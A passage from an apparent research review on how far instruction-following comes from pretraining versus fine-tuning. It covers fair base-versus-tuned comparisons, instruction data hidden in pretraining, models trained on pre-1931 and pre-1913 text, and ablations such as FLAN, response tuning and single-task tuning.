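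Results that favour the tuned models are easier to trust, because the sampling favoured the base models. On Math-500, a set of harder problems, tuning raised the score of the small Llama-3-3B from 29.0% to 67.2%. For large models, the result depended on the scoring program. Qwen3-14B's base version beat the tuned one by 10.8 points with one program and by 0.8 points with another. Part of the problem is that such programs can mark a correct answer wrong because a fraction is written differently.

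Other comparisons give mixed results. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested base and tuned models on their knowledge of statistical distributions. In every model family, the tuned model did as well as the base model or better, though all of them did poorly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found that Qwen-3 base models were slightly better at choosing between "a" and "an", while the tuned models were much better at choosing between "is" and "are" in sentences that involved a calculation. The base models could do the calculations, since they gave the correct number even after choosing the wrong verb. The paper's explanation is that the first task resembles pretraining text, while the second involves mathematics, which instruction tuning focuses on.

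### A fair comparison

Most of these disagreements come from choices that an experimenter can control. A fair comparison of a base model with its tuned version would include the following:

1. **Several prompts for each model.** These should include the bare request, a plain question-and-answer layout and the chat template, with an adjusted version if the base model stumbles over the original. Both models should get the same number of tries. The experimenter should pick the best prompt on separate questions, as OpenAI did with its prefix, because the highest of several scores on the test itself is partly luck. The other scores belong in the report too, since they show how sensitive each model is.
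2. **The tuned model's native template.** A tuned model should get at least one run in the exact format of its training, even if the main comparison uses a common one.
3. **Matched decoding.** Both models should make the same number of attempts by the same method and with the same maximum length. One temperature is not enough, because base models suffer more from high ones, so each model should run at zero and at a typical setting for chat.
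4. **Matched stopping rules.** The software should cut both models' replies at the same point, for instance where a new user's turn begins. This gives the base model free credit for stopping, which tuning teaches, so it is worth scoring the uncut replies as well.
5. **Scores with and without examples, for both models.** Bigoulaeva and colleagues' main comparison lacks the tuned model with examples, and so did OpenAI's.
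6. **The same scoring, with a check by hand.** In Bigoulaeva and colleagues' experiments, a tuned Mistral sometimes printed every answer option and put a tick emoji beside its choice, which made it hard for the scoring method to identify the answer.

Comparing all four scores from the fifth step helps separate the two effects of fine-tuning. If the base model scores lower than the fine-tuned model on the bare request but catches up when given examples, tuning has mainly made an existing ability easier to reach. If it still scores lower with its best prompt, either tuning added something or nobody has found the right prompt yet. Trying more prompts can make the second explanation less likely but can't rule it out, so the remaining difference is an upper estimate of what tuning added to the base model's abilities on that test.

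## Is a base model a clean control?

Many base models are not fully untuned, because they have read text that pairs requests with answers before fine-tuning begins.

Some instructions and answers end up in the training data by accident. People have asked and answered questions in web forums for decades, and since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 they have also posted their conversations with chatbots. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) gathered real requests from public sources, including 10.6 million from Stack Exchange, 7.5 million from Reddit, and 1.2 million from WildChat and LMSys Chat, two published collections of chatbot conversations. Such text is plentiful, but these counts don't measure how much of it any given model was trained on. Developers also add instructions and answers on purpose, often during mid-training.

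Suppose the tuned model scores T on bare requests and its base model scores B. Let B₀ be the score that the base model would have had if its training text had contained no instructions with answers. Then

T − B₀ = (T − B) + (B − B₀)

The usual comparison, between a fine-tuned model and its base model, measures only the effect of the last training stages. If the base model was already trained on instruction data, the effect of that data is counted as part of the effect of pretraining. This is harmless when the question is what the last stages did to one particular model, but misleading when the question is how far predicting ordinary text prepares a model to follow instructions.

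### What Olmo 3's base model had read

The second bracket is hard to study because few developers publish their training data. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception, and with *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) it released the data, code and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the model) for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The base models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of mostly web pages, scientific papers and code, then on 100 billion tokens of mid-training data, and finally on 50 or 100 billion tokens that included long documents.

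The mid-training data contain instructions and reasoning on purpose, to prepare the model for post-training. These are the parts that most resemble instruction tuning:

| Part of the mid-training data | Tokens (billions) | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 fine-tuning data | 1.1 | Conversations collected to fine-tune an earlier model |
| Flan | 5.0 | Older language tasks rewritten as instructions |
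| Reddit To Flashcards | 5.9 | Multiple-choice questions that GPT-4o mini made from Reddit posts |
| Wiki To RCQA | 3.0 | Questions and answers about Wikipedia passages |
| Nemotron synthetic QA | 5.0 | Machine-written questions and answers based on web pages |
| Nine sets of thinking traces | 8.3 | Step-by-step reasoning, mostly written by other models |

Together they come to about 28 billion tokens, or 28% of the mid-training data. A stricter count of only Tülu and Flan gives 6.1 billion. Even the larger figure is less than half a per cent of the base model's total training data, but small amounts of data can matter when they come late in training. These amounts are also large by the standards of fine-tuning. The Tülu part alone has about 1.45 million documents, about 1,400 times the 1,030 examples Hewitt and colleagues used to instruction-tune Llama-2-7B.

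The base model still looks untuned in one respect, because Ettinger and colleagues left chat markers out of its training data. In trials with the Tülu data, models trained on special marker tokens produced them in their answers to test questions. The measured GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answers. Writing the markers as ordinary text lowered the score only to 46.02. The final data use neither kind of marker and separate the turns of a conversation only with blank lines. A base model's trouble with a chat template is therefore weak evidence that it has never read a conversation.

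The choice of data also depended on how well the model did after fine-tuning. Ettinger and colleagues tested candidate mixtures in five rounds of full-length trials, and retested the resulting models after some supervised fine-tuning. The average score after fine-tuning rose from 35.2 with the first mixture to 37.3 with the last. Some of what later users gain by fine-tuning Olmo 3 may therefore depend on choices made for the base model.

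Models in the same family can also differ in whether they saw instruction data before fine-tuning. Hewitt and colleagues used OLMo-7B as a check because it had no deliberate instruction data, but the mid-training data for the later OLMo 2 included Flan, an instruction dataset.

### What Llama and Qwen disclose

Meta and Alibaba, which develop the widely used Llama and Qwen models, have published much less about their data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) divides the pretraining text into roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages. It does not state whether the data included pairs of instructions and responses, but it does state that the final phase of training contained no training sets from common benchmarks. The pretraining text runs to the end of 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, so it could include chatbot conversations.

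Meta also tested adding the training questions of GSM8K and of MATH, a set of competition problems, to the final phase. This improved the 8-billion-parameter model's validation scores by 24.0% on GSM8K and 6.4% on MATH, but hardly changed the 405-billion-parameter model's scores. A small amount of such data added late can therefore distort a small model's base score much more than a large model's.

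Qwen's pretraining data certainly includes instruction data, but the amount is unknown. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) states that the developers added instruction data covering many tasks, as they had for earlier Qwen models, to improve in-context learning and instruction-following. This data could be why Qwen 1.5's base model handled a chat template so well in *Base LLMs refuse too*, although nobody has tested that explanation on a version of the model trained without it.

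Later versions added more machine-written text. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes 18 trillion pretraining tokens, including data from the specialised model Qwen2.5-Math and text generated by instruction-tuned Qwen2 models. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes 36 trillion tokens, of which "trillions" are synthetic textbooks, questions with answers, instructions and code. Neither report gives the share of instructions. If instructions made up just 1% of one trillion tokens, they would total 10 billion, more than Tülu and Flan contribute to Olmo 3.

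A Qwen3 base model is a poor substitute for a model trained only on ordinary text. Munjal and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B's base version could match or beat its tuned version at mathematics, but both versions had probably been trained on many questions with answers.

### When random rewards seem to teach mathematics

An experiment with Qwen2.5 shows how badly an unknown training history can mislead researchers, although it tested mathematics rather than instruction-following. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning. Normally the model would earn a reward for a correct answer, but they also tried assigning rewards at random, regardless of whether the answer was correct.

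*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the later debate, reports that random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 of the MATH problems, by 21.4 percentage points, while true rewards raised it by 29.1. Without the random condition, researchers would have credited all 29.1 points to learning from correct answers, even though random rewards produced nearly three quarters of that gain. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse under the same treatment, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on problems from AIME 2025, a newer competition.

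One explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were already in the model's training data. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given 60% of each one, while Llama-3.1-8B managed 3.8%. To avoid contamination, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested models on newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training text, and found that only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that the developers' own report on Qwen2.5-Math acknowledges possible contamination because MATH's training and validation problems are so similar. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes that training with false rewards switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

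Contamination is probably not the whole explanation. The training algorithm limits how far a single update can change the probability of a token, and Shao and colleagues favoured the explanation that this limit may strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. In Qwen's case, that includes reasoning in the style of computer code. Other researchers think this effect is too small to explain the results and point to the strength of the model instead.

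Results from outside the Qwen family also count against an explanation based only on Qwen's data. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 checkpoint with random rewards on prompts that gave a general instruction to solve the mathematics problem but had random tokens in place of the problem. The checkpoint's accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens alone produced a sharply different result, so the instruction contributed to the gain. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

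Leaked questions don't always raise a score. Ettinger and colleagues found that GSM8K had leaked completely into their mid-training data, yet their model scored higher on the benchmark after they removed the leaked copies. Developers of another model had seen the same effect and blamed a difference in format between the leaked questions and the test.

Under any of these explanations, if a reward contains no information about the answers, most of the ability that appears during training must have been in the model already, whether as memorised solutions or as a way of working through problems. The same could be true of instruction-following. A base model trained on a million conversations may start answering after almost any nudge towards a chat format, and an experimenter who doesn't know about those conversations will attribute too much of the behaviour to the nudge.

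### An earlier checkpoint

For a model like Olmo 3, the last checkpoint before mid-training is a better control than the finished base model. The earlier checkpoint was trained on web pages and forum posts, but not on the conversations, Flan tasks or thinking traces that the developers added later. Ettinger and colleagues released checkpoints from every stage, so anyone can run this one.

An early checkpoint has two weaknesses of its own as a control. Training normally ends with a period in which the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, falls towards zero, and scores usually improve as it falls. A checkpoint saved before that period may therefore score badly for reasons unrelated to instructions. Mid-training also includes a lot of mathematics and code, so the gap between the early checkpoint and the final chat model would combine the effects of instructions and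 everything else in those 100 billion tokens.

The remedy for both problems is to continue training from the early checkpoint twice, for equally long and with the same learning rates, and leave the instruction data out of one run. Ettinger and colleagues did almost exactly this to decide whether the data were worth including. One run used the full mixture from the third round of trials, and the other left out the instructions and thinking traces but trained on the same number of tokens.

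| Score of the base model | Without instructions and thinking traces | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 48.8 | 50.7 |
| Mathematics | 43.1 | 48.7 |
| Answering questions in free text | 66.7 | 68.1 |
| Code | 23.3 | 24.4 |

The early instruction data therefore changed the base model, most of all in mathematics. But the run removed both instructions and thinking traces, and the thinking traces may explain the change in mathematics. The scores also come from standard tests for base models, not from AlpacaEval or IFEval, so they don't measure how much the data helped the model answer a bare request. Testing the two models on bare requests, before and after identical fine-tuning, would measure that.

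Using an early checkpoint as the control does not avoid accidental instruction data. Forum questions and chatbot conversations can appear anywhere in trillions of tokens of web text, so even the earliest useful checkpoint has already been trained on a large sample of them.

### Pretraining on nothing but instructions

The opposite approach is to fill pretraining with instructions and see whether the model needs a separate fine-tuning stage. Patel and colleagues did this by turning about 18 million of the requests they had gathered into templates, with blanks in place of specific details. They then searched a pretraining corpus for documents that could fill the blanks and supply an answer. For example, an email discussion about flossing matched a template about the effects of a medical condition, which became "what effects does diabetes have?" At least 80% of each answer had to be copied from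 the document. A judge model rated the instruction-answer pairs from 1 to 5, and they kept only those rated 4 or higher.

They applied the method to two collections of web text, of about 23 billion and about 300 billion tokens, and trained models with 1.8 billion parameters from scratch. Some models were trained on the original documents and others on the same number of tokens of pairs made from them.

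| Test | 23B tokens, documents | 23B tokens, pairs | 300B tokens, documents | 300B tokens, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixEval, mostly knowledge questions (%) | 17.8 | 31.7 | 24.0 | 33.0 |
| MixEval, hard questions (%) | 14.0 | 19.2 | 17.1 | 21.8 |
| MT-Bench-101, user requests (out of 10) | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| AlpacaEval win rate of pairs over documents (%) | – | 73.6 | – | 63.6 |

The pairs also beat those produced by earlier methods of turning documents into questions, with AlpacaEval win rates between 65% and 76%. Many of the questions from those earlier methods, such as "What club does Helen like?", make sense only alongside their source document. Variety and resemblance to real requests may therefore matter more than the question-and-answer format itself.

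These results refute the claim that a model needs a separate fine-tuning stage before it can follow instructions. In Rothman's model of causes, pretraining on instruction pairs is another combination that produces instruction-following. Instruction data could still be necessary, since the language model had been trained on about a billion instructions by the end of the larger run.

The results are weaker evidence about how much the instruction format contributes. Patel and colleagues inspected the outputs and found that all their models answered reasonably well, including those trained only on documents. Those models received each request between the labels "Instruction:" and "Answer:", and this small amount of prompting was evidently enough to make them reply. The win rates therefore compare the quality of the models' answers, not whether the models answered a request or just continued the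 text.

Some of the improvement also comes from filtering. At 300 billion tokens, the win rate over ordinary documents was 54.9% before the judge model removed the poorer pairs and 63.6% after. At 23 billion tokens, the filter made little difference (72.1% before and 73.6% after). The advantage on AlpacaEval was smaller for larger models, falling from 65.1% at 300 million parameters to 59.0% at 7 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model also scored slightly lower on MT-Bench-101 than the same model trained on documents.

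The main comparison has no model that was trained on ordinary documents and then instruction-tuned, so we can't tell from these figures whether spreading instructions through pretraining works better than saving them for the end. The new model didn't need fine-tuning partly because the method relied on models that were already fine-tuned. A tuned Llama with 70 billion parameters generated the examples used to train smaller models to build the pairs.

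### Models that have never read a chatbot

The cleanest controls now available are models trained on historical text, because a book from 1900 cannot contain ChatGPT conversations, web forums or instruction-tuning datasets. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model they trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on web pages, using the same architecture and the same amount of computation.

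Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) went further back with TypewriterLM in *A Language Model from 1913*. The model has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained for about two and a half passes over 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text comes from books in Harvard's library.

Old text contains requests and answers. The TypewriterLM corpus includes parliamentary debates, criminal trials and literary dialogues, and Luo and colleagues found catechisms in it that they could use as examples of conversation. But it has nothing written for or by an AI assistant. If a model pretrained on this corpus follows instructions after fine-tuning, pretraining can have contributed only what can be learned from ordinary human writing.

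Levine and colleagues fine-tuned Talkie in three steps. They first trained it on pairs of instructions and responses that they extracted from old reference works, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used preference training, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge of Talkie's responses. During this step, the judge's average rating for instruction-following on a separate set of prompts rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they did more supervised training on conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

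The rise of 1.4 points measures only part of the effect of fine-tuning, since Talkie had already learned from the reference works before preference training began. Claude provided both the training signal and the final rating, so some of the rise may reflect its particular preferences. After this training, an earlier version of Talkie with 7 billion parameters responded in lists, a habit it probably didn't learn from etiquette manuals.

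TypewriterLM's tuning data leave less room for modern influence. Apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", every word of a response had to come from the historical passage it was based on, with some allowance for inflected forms and scanning errors. One version of the model was trained on 1,000 such responses plus 30 dialogues. Claude Opus wrote most of the instructions for these, and people checked them. The other version was trained on 287,860 instruction-response pairs. TypewriterLM wrote the instructions for these after training on the first 1,000, but a modern model filtered the results.

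Luo and colleagues kept only the benchmark prompts that TypewriterLM, with its 1913 cutoff, could plausibly answer, which left 376 of AlpacaEval's 805 and 263 of IFEval's 541. On AlpacaEval, they compared it with GPT-1900, a smaller historical model tuned on responses that modern models had written freely. TypewriterLM won 46.5% of comparisons when tuned on the small dataset and 42.0% when tuned on the large one. On IFEval, neither version differed significantly from GPT-1900 on any of the four measures. Compared with Talkie, the large-dataset version was significantly worse on one measure and the small-dataset version was significantly worse on all four.

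These tests show that tuning on historically worded responses can bring a model close to the level of one tuned on modern responses. They don't measure the effect of tuning itself, because they compared tuned models only with other tuned models. They also found no significant differences on 263 prompts, but could have missed real ones. The best evidence comparing a model before and after tuning is a test of memory.

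### Knowing an event and answering a question about it

Luo and colleagues collected 1,744 events from Wikipedia's timelines and asked each model whether it knew the event and, if so, what it was and when it happened. Under the strict standard, a correct answer had to give the right year and add something true that the question had not mentioned. The relaxed standard required only the addition. These are the results for events before each model's cutoff:

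| Model | Strict (%) | Relaxed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie, base | 2.9 | 8.8 |
| Talkie, tuned | 34.5 | 53.3 |
| TypewriterLM, base | 0.9 | 6.1 |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 1,030 examples | 3.6 | 20.5 |
| TypewriterLM, tuned on 287,860 examples | 6.2 | 20.3 |

After tuning, Talkie went from about 21 strictly correct answers to about 248, out of 719 events. Tuning may have taught it about the events, or taught it to answer questions about events it already knew.

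TypewriterLM's results support elicitation. On the relaxed standard, the small dataset added correct answers on about 83 events, and its 1,030 examples, on all sorts of subjects, are unlikely to have taught that many. The large dataset had 280 times as many examples and produced almost the same relaxed score. If tuning had worked mainly by supplying facts, the large dataset should have raised that score further. It did raise the strict score, perhaps because giving an exact year takes more practice.

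Luo and colleagues also measured how well each model predicted descriptions of events, in bits per byte of text (lower is better). If a model had learned about the events during tuning, its score should fall. For events before the cutoff, Talkie's score rose from 1.138 to 1.320 after tuning. TypewriterLM's barely changed with the large dataset (1.235 to 1.227) and rose to 1.958 with the small one. These results give no sign that the models learned new history during tuning, but the evidence is indirect because tuning also changes how well a model predicts text in general.

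Talkie's much larger gain is harder to interpret because its tuning data included encyclopedias and its later conversations were with a model with detailed knowledge of the period's history. Some of the 34.5% may therefore reflect new knowledge, or old knowledge that the encyclopedia entries reinforced.

The test also did not give the base model a few worked examples in the prompt, a control that mattered a lot for modern base models. A historical base model might do better on event recall after seeing several questions with answers, as Llama-2-13B's base model did on GSM8K. Until someone tries that, the gap between 2.9% and 34.5% shows how much tuning changed Talkie's answers to direct questions, but not how much knowledge only tuning could bring out.

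### How clean the historical models are

Both historical models were trained on some text from after their cutoffs. Levine and colleagues report that the 13-billion-parameter Talkie can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An early version of TypewriterLM could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced that answer to a journal of the US House of Representatives, which the library catalogue dates by the first year of the series, 1789. Such leaks are rare in their test, where no model answered more than 0.9% of questions about events after its cutoff under the relaxed standard.

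Even a few such documents are a serious problem for a study of historical foresight. They matter less here, because a congressional journal from the 1960s contains no chatbot transcripts. The catalogue error could have let in much more recent volumes, but none of the traced cases involve text from an AI system.

Modern models had far more influence on the tuning. They wrote instructions, filtered pairs, judged responses and, in Talkie's case, supplied one side of the conversations. This happened after pretraining, so the base models remain good controls. The evidence therefore supports the claim that fine-tuning can produce instruction-following in a model pretrained without chatbot text. It gives weaker support to the claim that historical text alone would be enough for the tuning.

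Talkie's modern twin could show how much web text adds. Comparing the gains from tuning would take four scores:

difference in gains = (tuned Talkie − base Talkie) − (tuned twin − base twin)

If the twin's base model already answered more requests than Talkie's, and tuning added much less to it, web text would probably have taught the twin some of this behaviour before tuning. Similar base scores and similar gains would suggest that web text matters little for it. Levine and colleagues compare the two only as base models. They report no tuned version of the twin, and the project's Hugging Face page, talkie-lm, lists only its base model. The weights are public, though, so another team could tune both models on the same data.

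Even then, the two models would differ in more than their exposure to chatbots and forums. Machines transcribed most of the old text from scans, with many errors. In Levine and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on such transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same computation. Simple cleaning of the text raised this to about 70%. If tuning improves Talkie and its twin by different amounts, the difference could therefore come from the quality of the text as well as its content.

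## Which part of the fine-tuning produces the behaviour?

Talkie and TypewriterLM answered far more questions after fine-tuning, although almost none of their pretraining text was recent enough to mention a chatbot. Fine-tuning must therefore have contributed something, but it has several components: instructions, responses, the pairing of each response with its instruction, a chat template, an end-of-sequence token and extra training steps. Researchers separate them with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component and measure what changes. If a model still follows instructions after training without a component, that component wasn't necessary, at least for that model and that test.

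### Taking the instructions out of the tuning data

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) ran some of the first of these ablations in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They started with a Google base model with 137 billion parameters. They sorted 62 existing datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation or sentiment analysis, and wrote ten templates for each dataset that turned its examples into requests. They called the model fine-tuned on these requests FLAN.

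"Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" tested FLAN on types of task it had not practised by leaving whole clusters of similar datasets out of its training. The model tested on natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another) had trained on no inference or paraphrasing data, because the two tasks are so similar. With its best template, FLAN beat GPT-3 given no examples on 20 of 25 datasets. GPT-3 was a different base model, so the comparison with FLAN's own base model is more informative. Tuning improved most scores, but helped on only three of seven commonsense and pronoun-resolution tasks. Those tasks consist of unfinished text, which a base model can complete without any instruction.

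To test whether the gains came from the instructions or just from practising many tasks, Wei and colleagues trained two more versions without instructions. In a translation task, one version saw only the English sentence, such as "The dog runs.", and had to produce the French. The other saw the names of the task and dataset before the English sentence. Both versions did substantially worse than FLAN on four held-out clusters, and Wei and colleagues concluded that training with instructions is crucial.

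The version with bare inputs is weak evidence for that. At test time it received full instructions, since otherwise it could not have known which task to do, so it faced a format absent from its tuning. The version with labels is a better control because Wei and colleagues also tested it with labels. It still did worse, though the name of an unfamiliar dataset gives a model much less information about the task than a sentence explaining it.

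Two other ablations varied the number of task clusters and the size of the model. Average performance on three held-out clusters rose as the tuning data grew from one cluster to seven, and had not levelled off at seven. Sentiment analysis was the only added cluster that produced almost no improvement. Tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for the models with 68 and 137 billion parameters, but lowered it for those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the tuning tasks may have used up the small models' capacity. Later models of that size, such as Llama-2-7B, clearly gain from tuning, so the drop seems specific to these models and tasks.

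### Taking out the meaning

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the instructions. They used a collection of 756 training tasks and 119 test tasks. Each prompt contains a task description, one or two worked examples and the input to process. Their model was a version of Google's T5 with only 770 million parameters.

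They first removed the meaning from the task descriptions. In one task, the model must choose which of two sentences would make a story incoherent and answer 1 or 2. The simplified description reads "Label: 1. Label: 2." For tasks that require free text, they deleted the description altogether. Models trained and tested this way scored almost the same as those trained and tested with the full descriptions.

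The next experiment kept the descriptions but falsified the worked examples, giving each an answer of the right kind with the wrong content. This made almost no difference with up to 50 training items per task. With 200, the model trained on correct examples did slightly better.

Much of the measured gain on classification tasks came from learning the format of an answer. The untuned T5 got 12.78% right, mostly because only 27% of its replies were permitted labels. Tuning on one item per task raised that share to 97% and accuracy to 43%, which is no better than the 42.6% expected from picking a permitted label at random. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%.

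The same problem can make a good model score poorly. T0, a model that another team had instruction-tuned, scored 34.03% on these tasks, below random guessing. When Kung and Peng forced it to choose among the permitted labels, it scored 51.31%.

A description can also help a model that shows little sign of understanding it. In one task the model has to decide what a number in a text refers to, and the description mentions the label "REFERENCE" eight times. The model trained on full descriptions gave that label in 55% of cases, compared with 4% for the model trained on simplified ones. "REFERENCE" was the right label for 94% of the test items, so the first model scored far higher on word overlap with the correct answers, although neither model got any of those items exactly right.

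However, Kung and Peng never removed all information about the task. The prompts with a simplified description still included two correct examples, and the prompts with false examples still included the full description. A person could often work out the task from either. False examples at test time lowered the scores, so the tuned models were using the examples to some extent.

They later repeated the test with two larger models: LLaMA-7B, a base model, and Alpaca-7B, the same model after tuning on 52,000 varied instructions.

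| Model | Description at test | Classification, exact match (%) | Free text, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, untuned | Full | 4.40 | 14.31 |
| LLaMA-7B, tuned with full descriptions | Full | 59.19 | 48.80 |
| LLaMA-7B, tuned with simplified descriptions | Simplified | 56.61 | 45.75 |
| Alpaca-7B, no further tuning | Full | 45.08 | 44.40 |
| Alpaca-7B, no further tuning | Simplified | 41.66 | 34.80 |

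Removing the meaning from the training data reduced LLaMA's classification gain of more than 50 points by about 3 points. But Alpaca scored almost 10 points lower on free-text tasks without the descriptions, so it had been using them. Tuning on these tasks evidently did little to make the models rely on the descriptions, but that doesn't mean tuned models in general ignore their prompts.

Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models on 122,806 examples with none, some or all of the instructions damaged, for instance by deleting, shuffling or misspelling a quarter of the words. Llama-3.1-8B scored 58.4 on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K whether all of its training instructions were intact or all were damaged. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 66.2 after training on damaged instructions and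 63.0 after training on intact ones.

These scores are weak evidence about instruction-following, because the untuned model already scored 56.3 and 64.5 on the same two tests. A test can't show which part of tuning matters if tuning as a whole barely changes the score. Also, a reader can still understand most instructions after a quarter of the words have changed.

### Training on responses alone

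Most of these tasks have short answers that a program can check. Requests to a chatbot usually call for longer and more varied replies, and there the evidence against the need for instructions is stronger. In their response-tuning experiment, Hewitt and colleagues replaced every instruction in the training data with an empty string:

loss = (1/k) · Σ −log p(responseᵢ | empty string)

Response tuning keeps the chat template but leaves the user's turn empty, so it trains p(response) instead of p(response | instruction). It can teach a model what responses look like and where they end, but not which response belongs to which instruction. Hewitt and colleagues write in their blog post that the idea came from another project, in which Hewitt deleted the instructions as an extreme case of poor data and expected the model to produce nonsense.

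The response-tuned models and their instruction-tuned opponents were both trained on LIMA, a hand-picked instruction dataset of 1,030 examples. After response tuning, Llama-2-7B won 43.3% of its comparisons. OLMo-7B won 43.7%, even though its pretraining contained no deliberate instruction data. Both base models had won less than 5%.

The template might have supplied the missing information, because it marks the two turns with the words "user" and "assistant", and a base model may already associate an assistant with answering. Hewitt and colleagues therefore trained Llama again with the neutral markers A and B, and response tuning still had a 41.8% win rate.

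Responses can also reveal their instructions. An answer that begins "Here are some common concerns about using tree planting projects to create carbon offsets" contains most of the question. GPT-4 found 99 such openings among the 1,030 responses and rewrote them. OLMo's win rate was then 43.3%, almost the same as before, although results varied much more across the five training runs (a standard deviation of 5.3 points instead of 1.7). The rewriting removed only restatements at the start. A response about carbon offsets still shows what kind of question it answers, and no experiment with real responses can hide that completely.

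An, Kim and Kim (2024) independently developed the same method in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*. They left out the user's turn entirely, including its marker, and tested the method more broadly, using four base models from three companies and the responses from three datasets, with between 1,000 and 52,000 examples. People judged the models' replies to 805 instructions.

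Evaluators found an average of 84% of the replies from response-tuned Gemma 2 2B acceptable across the three datasets, and 90% of those from the 9-billion-parameter version. Base models rarely produced a valid response. The two tuned Gemmas won 37.6% and 40.0% of length-controlled comparisons against models tuned on full pairs, slightly less than Hewitt and colleagues' models did. Hewitt and colleagues had used only one of the three datasets, LIMA, and had used different base models and a different training method, so the agreement is good evidence that the effect is not peculiar to one set-up.

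An and colleagues also tried the method with refusals of unsafe requests, again leaving out the requests themselves. Each refusal explained which safety rule applied. The trained models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on request-response pairs, so they must have connected those requests with a type of reply they had only seen on its own. The explanations probably helped, because a refusal that names the forbidden activity also indicates what was requested.

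Including instructions in the fine-tuning data helps somewhat. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.6% when tuned on responses alone, 51.0% when tuned on instruction-response pairs, and 55.7% with no tuning. For Gemma 2 9B, the two kinds of tuning differed by only 1.4 points.

### Ranking the right response first

If base models can already connect requests with answers, it is odd that they so seldom answer. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that a base model prefers the right answer to a wrong one but prefers something else, such as another request, to both. To test the first half of this, they drew two unrelated pairs of instructions and responses and checked whether

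p(response | instruction) > p(response′ | instruction)

where response′ belongs to the other instruction. A model that ignored the instruction would pass half the time on average. Llama-2-7B's base model passed for 80.4% of pairs and its instruction-tuned version for 77.4%. For OLMo the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. By this measure, instruction tuning did not improve the match between requests and answers at all.

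**An invented example** shows how a model can pass this test and still not answer. Suppose that a base model reads "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" and gives three possible continuations these relative weights:

| Continuation | Before tuning | After response tuning |
|---|---|---|
| "Give me a recipe for cake" | 100 | 100 |
| A tiramisu recipe | 1 | 1,000 |
| An account of the first ice rink | 0.01 | 10 |

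Before tuning, the recipe is 100 times more likely than the ice rink, but another request is more likely than either, so the model writes that. Response tuning makes any text that looks like a response 1,000 times more likely, whatever it is about. The recipe is still 100 times more likely than the ice rink, but it is now also the most likely continuation.

The ranking test is easy to pass, though, because even a model with no tendency to answer anything would assign text about mascarpone a higher probability after a sentence that mentions tiramisu. A harder test would compare the recipe with a history of tiramisu, since both match the topic of the request but only the recipe answers it.

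The test is too hard in another way, because it compares the probabilities of whole responses, which shrink with every token. If a model gives each token of a 100-token correct answer a probability of 0.6, the whole answer has a probability of about 6 × 10⁻²³. An irrelevant ten-token answer at 0.3 per token has a far higher probability, about 6 × 10⁻⁶. Length alone may explain some of the 20% of pairs that Llama ranked wrongly, so the percentages are better for comparing models than for judging how well any one of them matches answers to requests.

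A later finding seems to contradict the idea that tuning works by making responses more likely. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the average log probability of the training responses, given their prompts, had hardly changed, while that of the prompts had fallen.

The two findings are compatible if tuning greatly changes the probability of only a few tokens. Suppose the first token of a 200-token response goes from a probability of 0.001 to 0.5. Its log probability rises by 6.2, but the average per token rises by only 0.03. That one token can still decide whether the model begins an answer or another request. The drop in the probability of prompts also fits, since a model that is less likely to produce requests is less likely to continue one request with another. But the drop may be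 a side effect of the loss, because the probability of prompts rose again in Llama and Gemma when the paper's training also gave weight to them.

### Training on a single task

Response tuning still trained the models on good, varied responses. To test whether that was necessary, Hewitt and colleagues used instruction-response pairs from a single narrow task, whose responses would be wrong for almost any other request. They trained separate models on Python snippets, school mathematics problems, poems, recipes and chess games, and compared each with a model tuned on LIMA.

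| Tuning data | Examples | Llama-2-7B win rate (%) | OLMo-7B win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Python snippets | 374 | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| School mathematics | 1,000 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9 | 21.9 |
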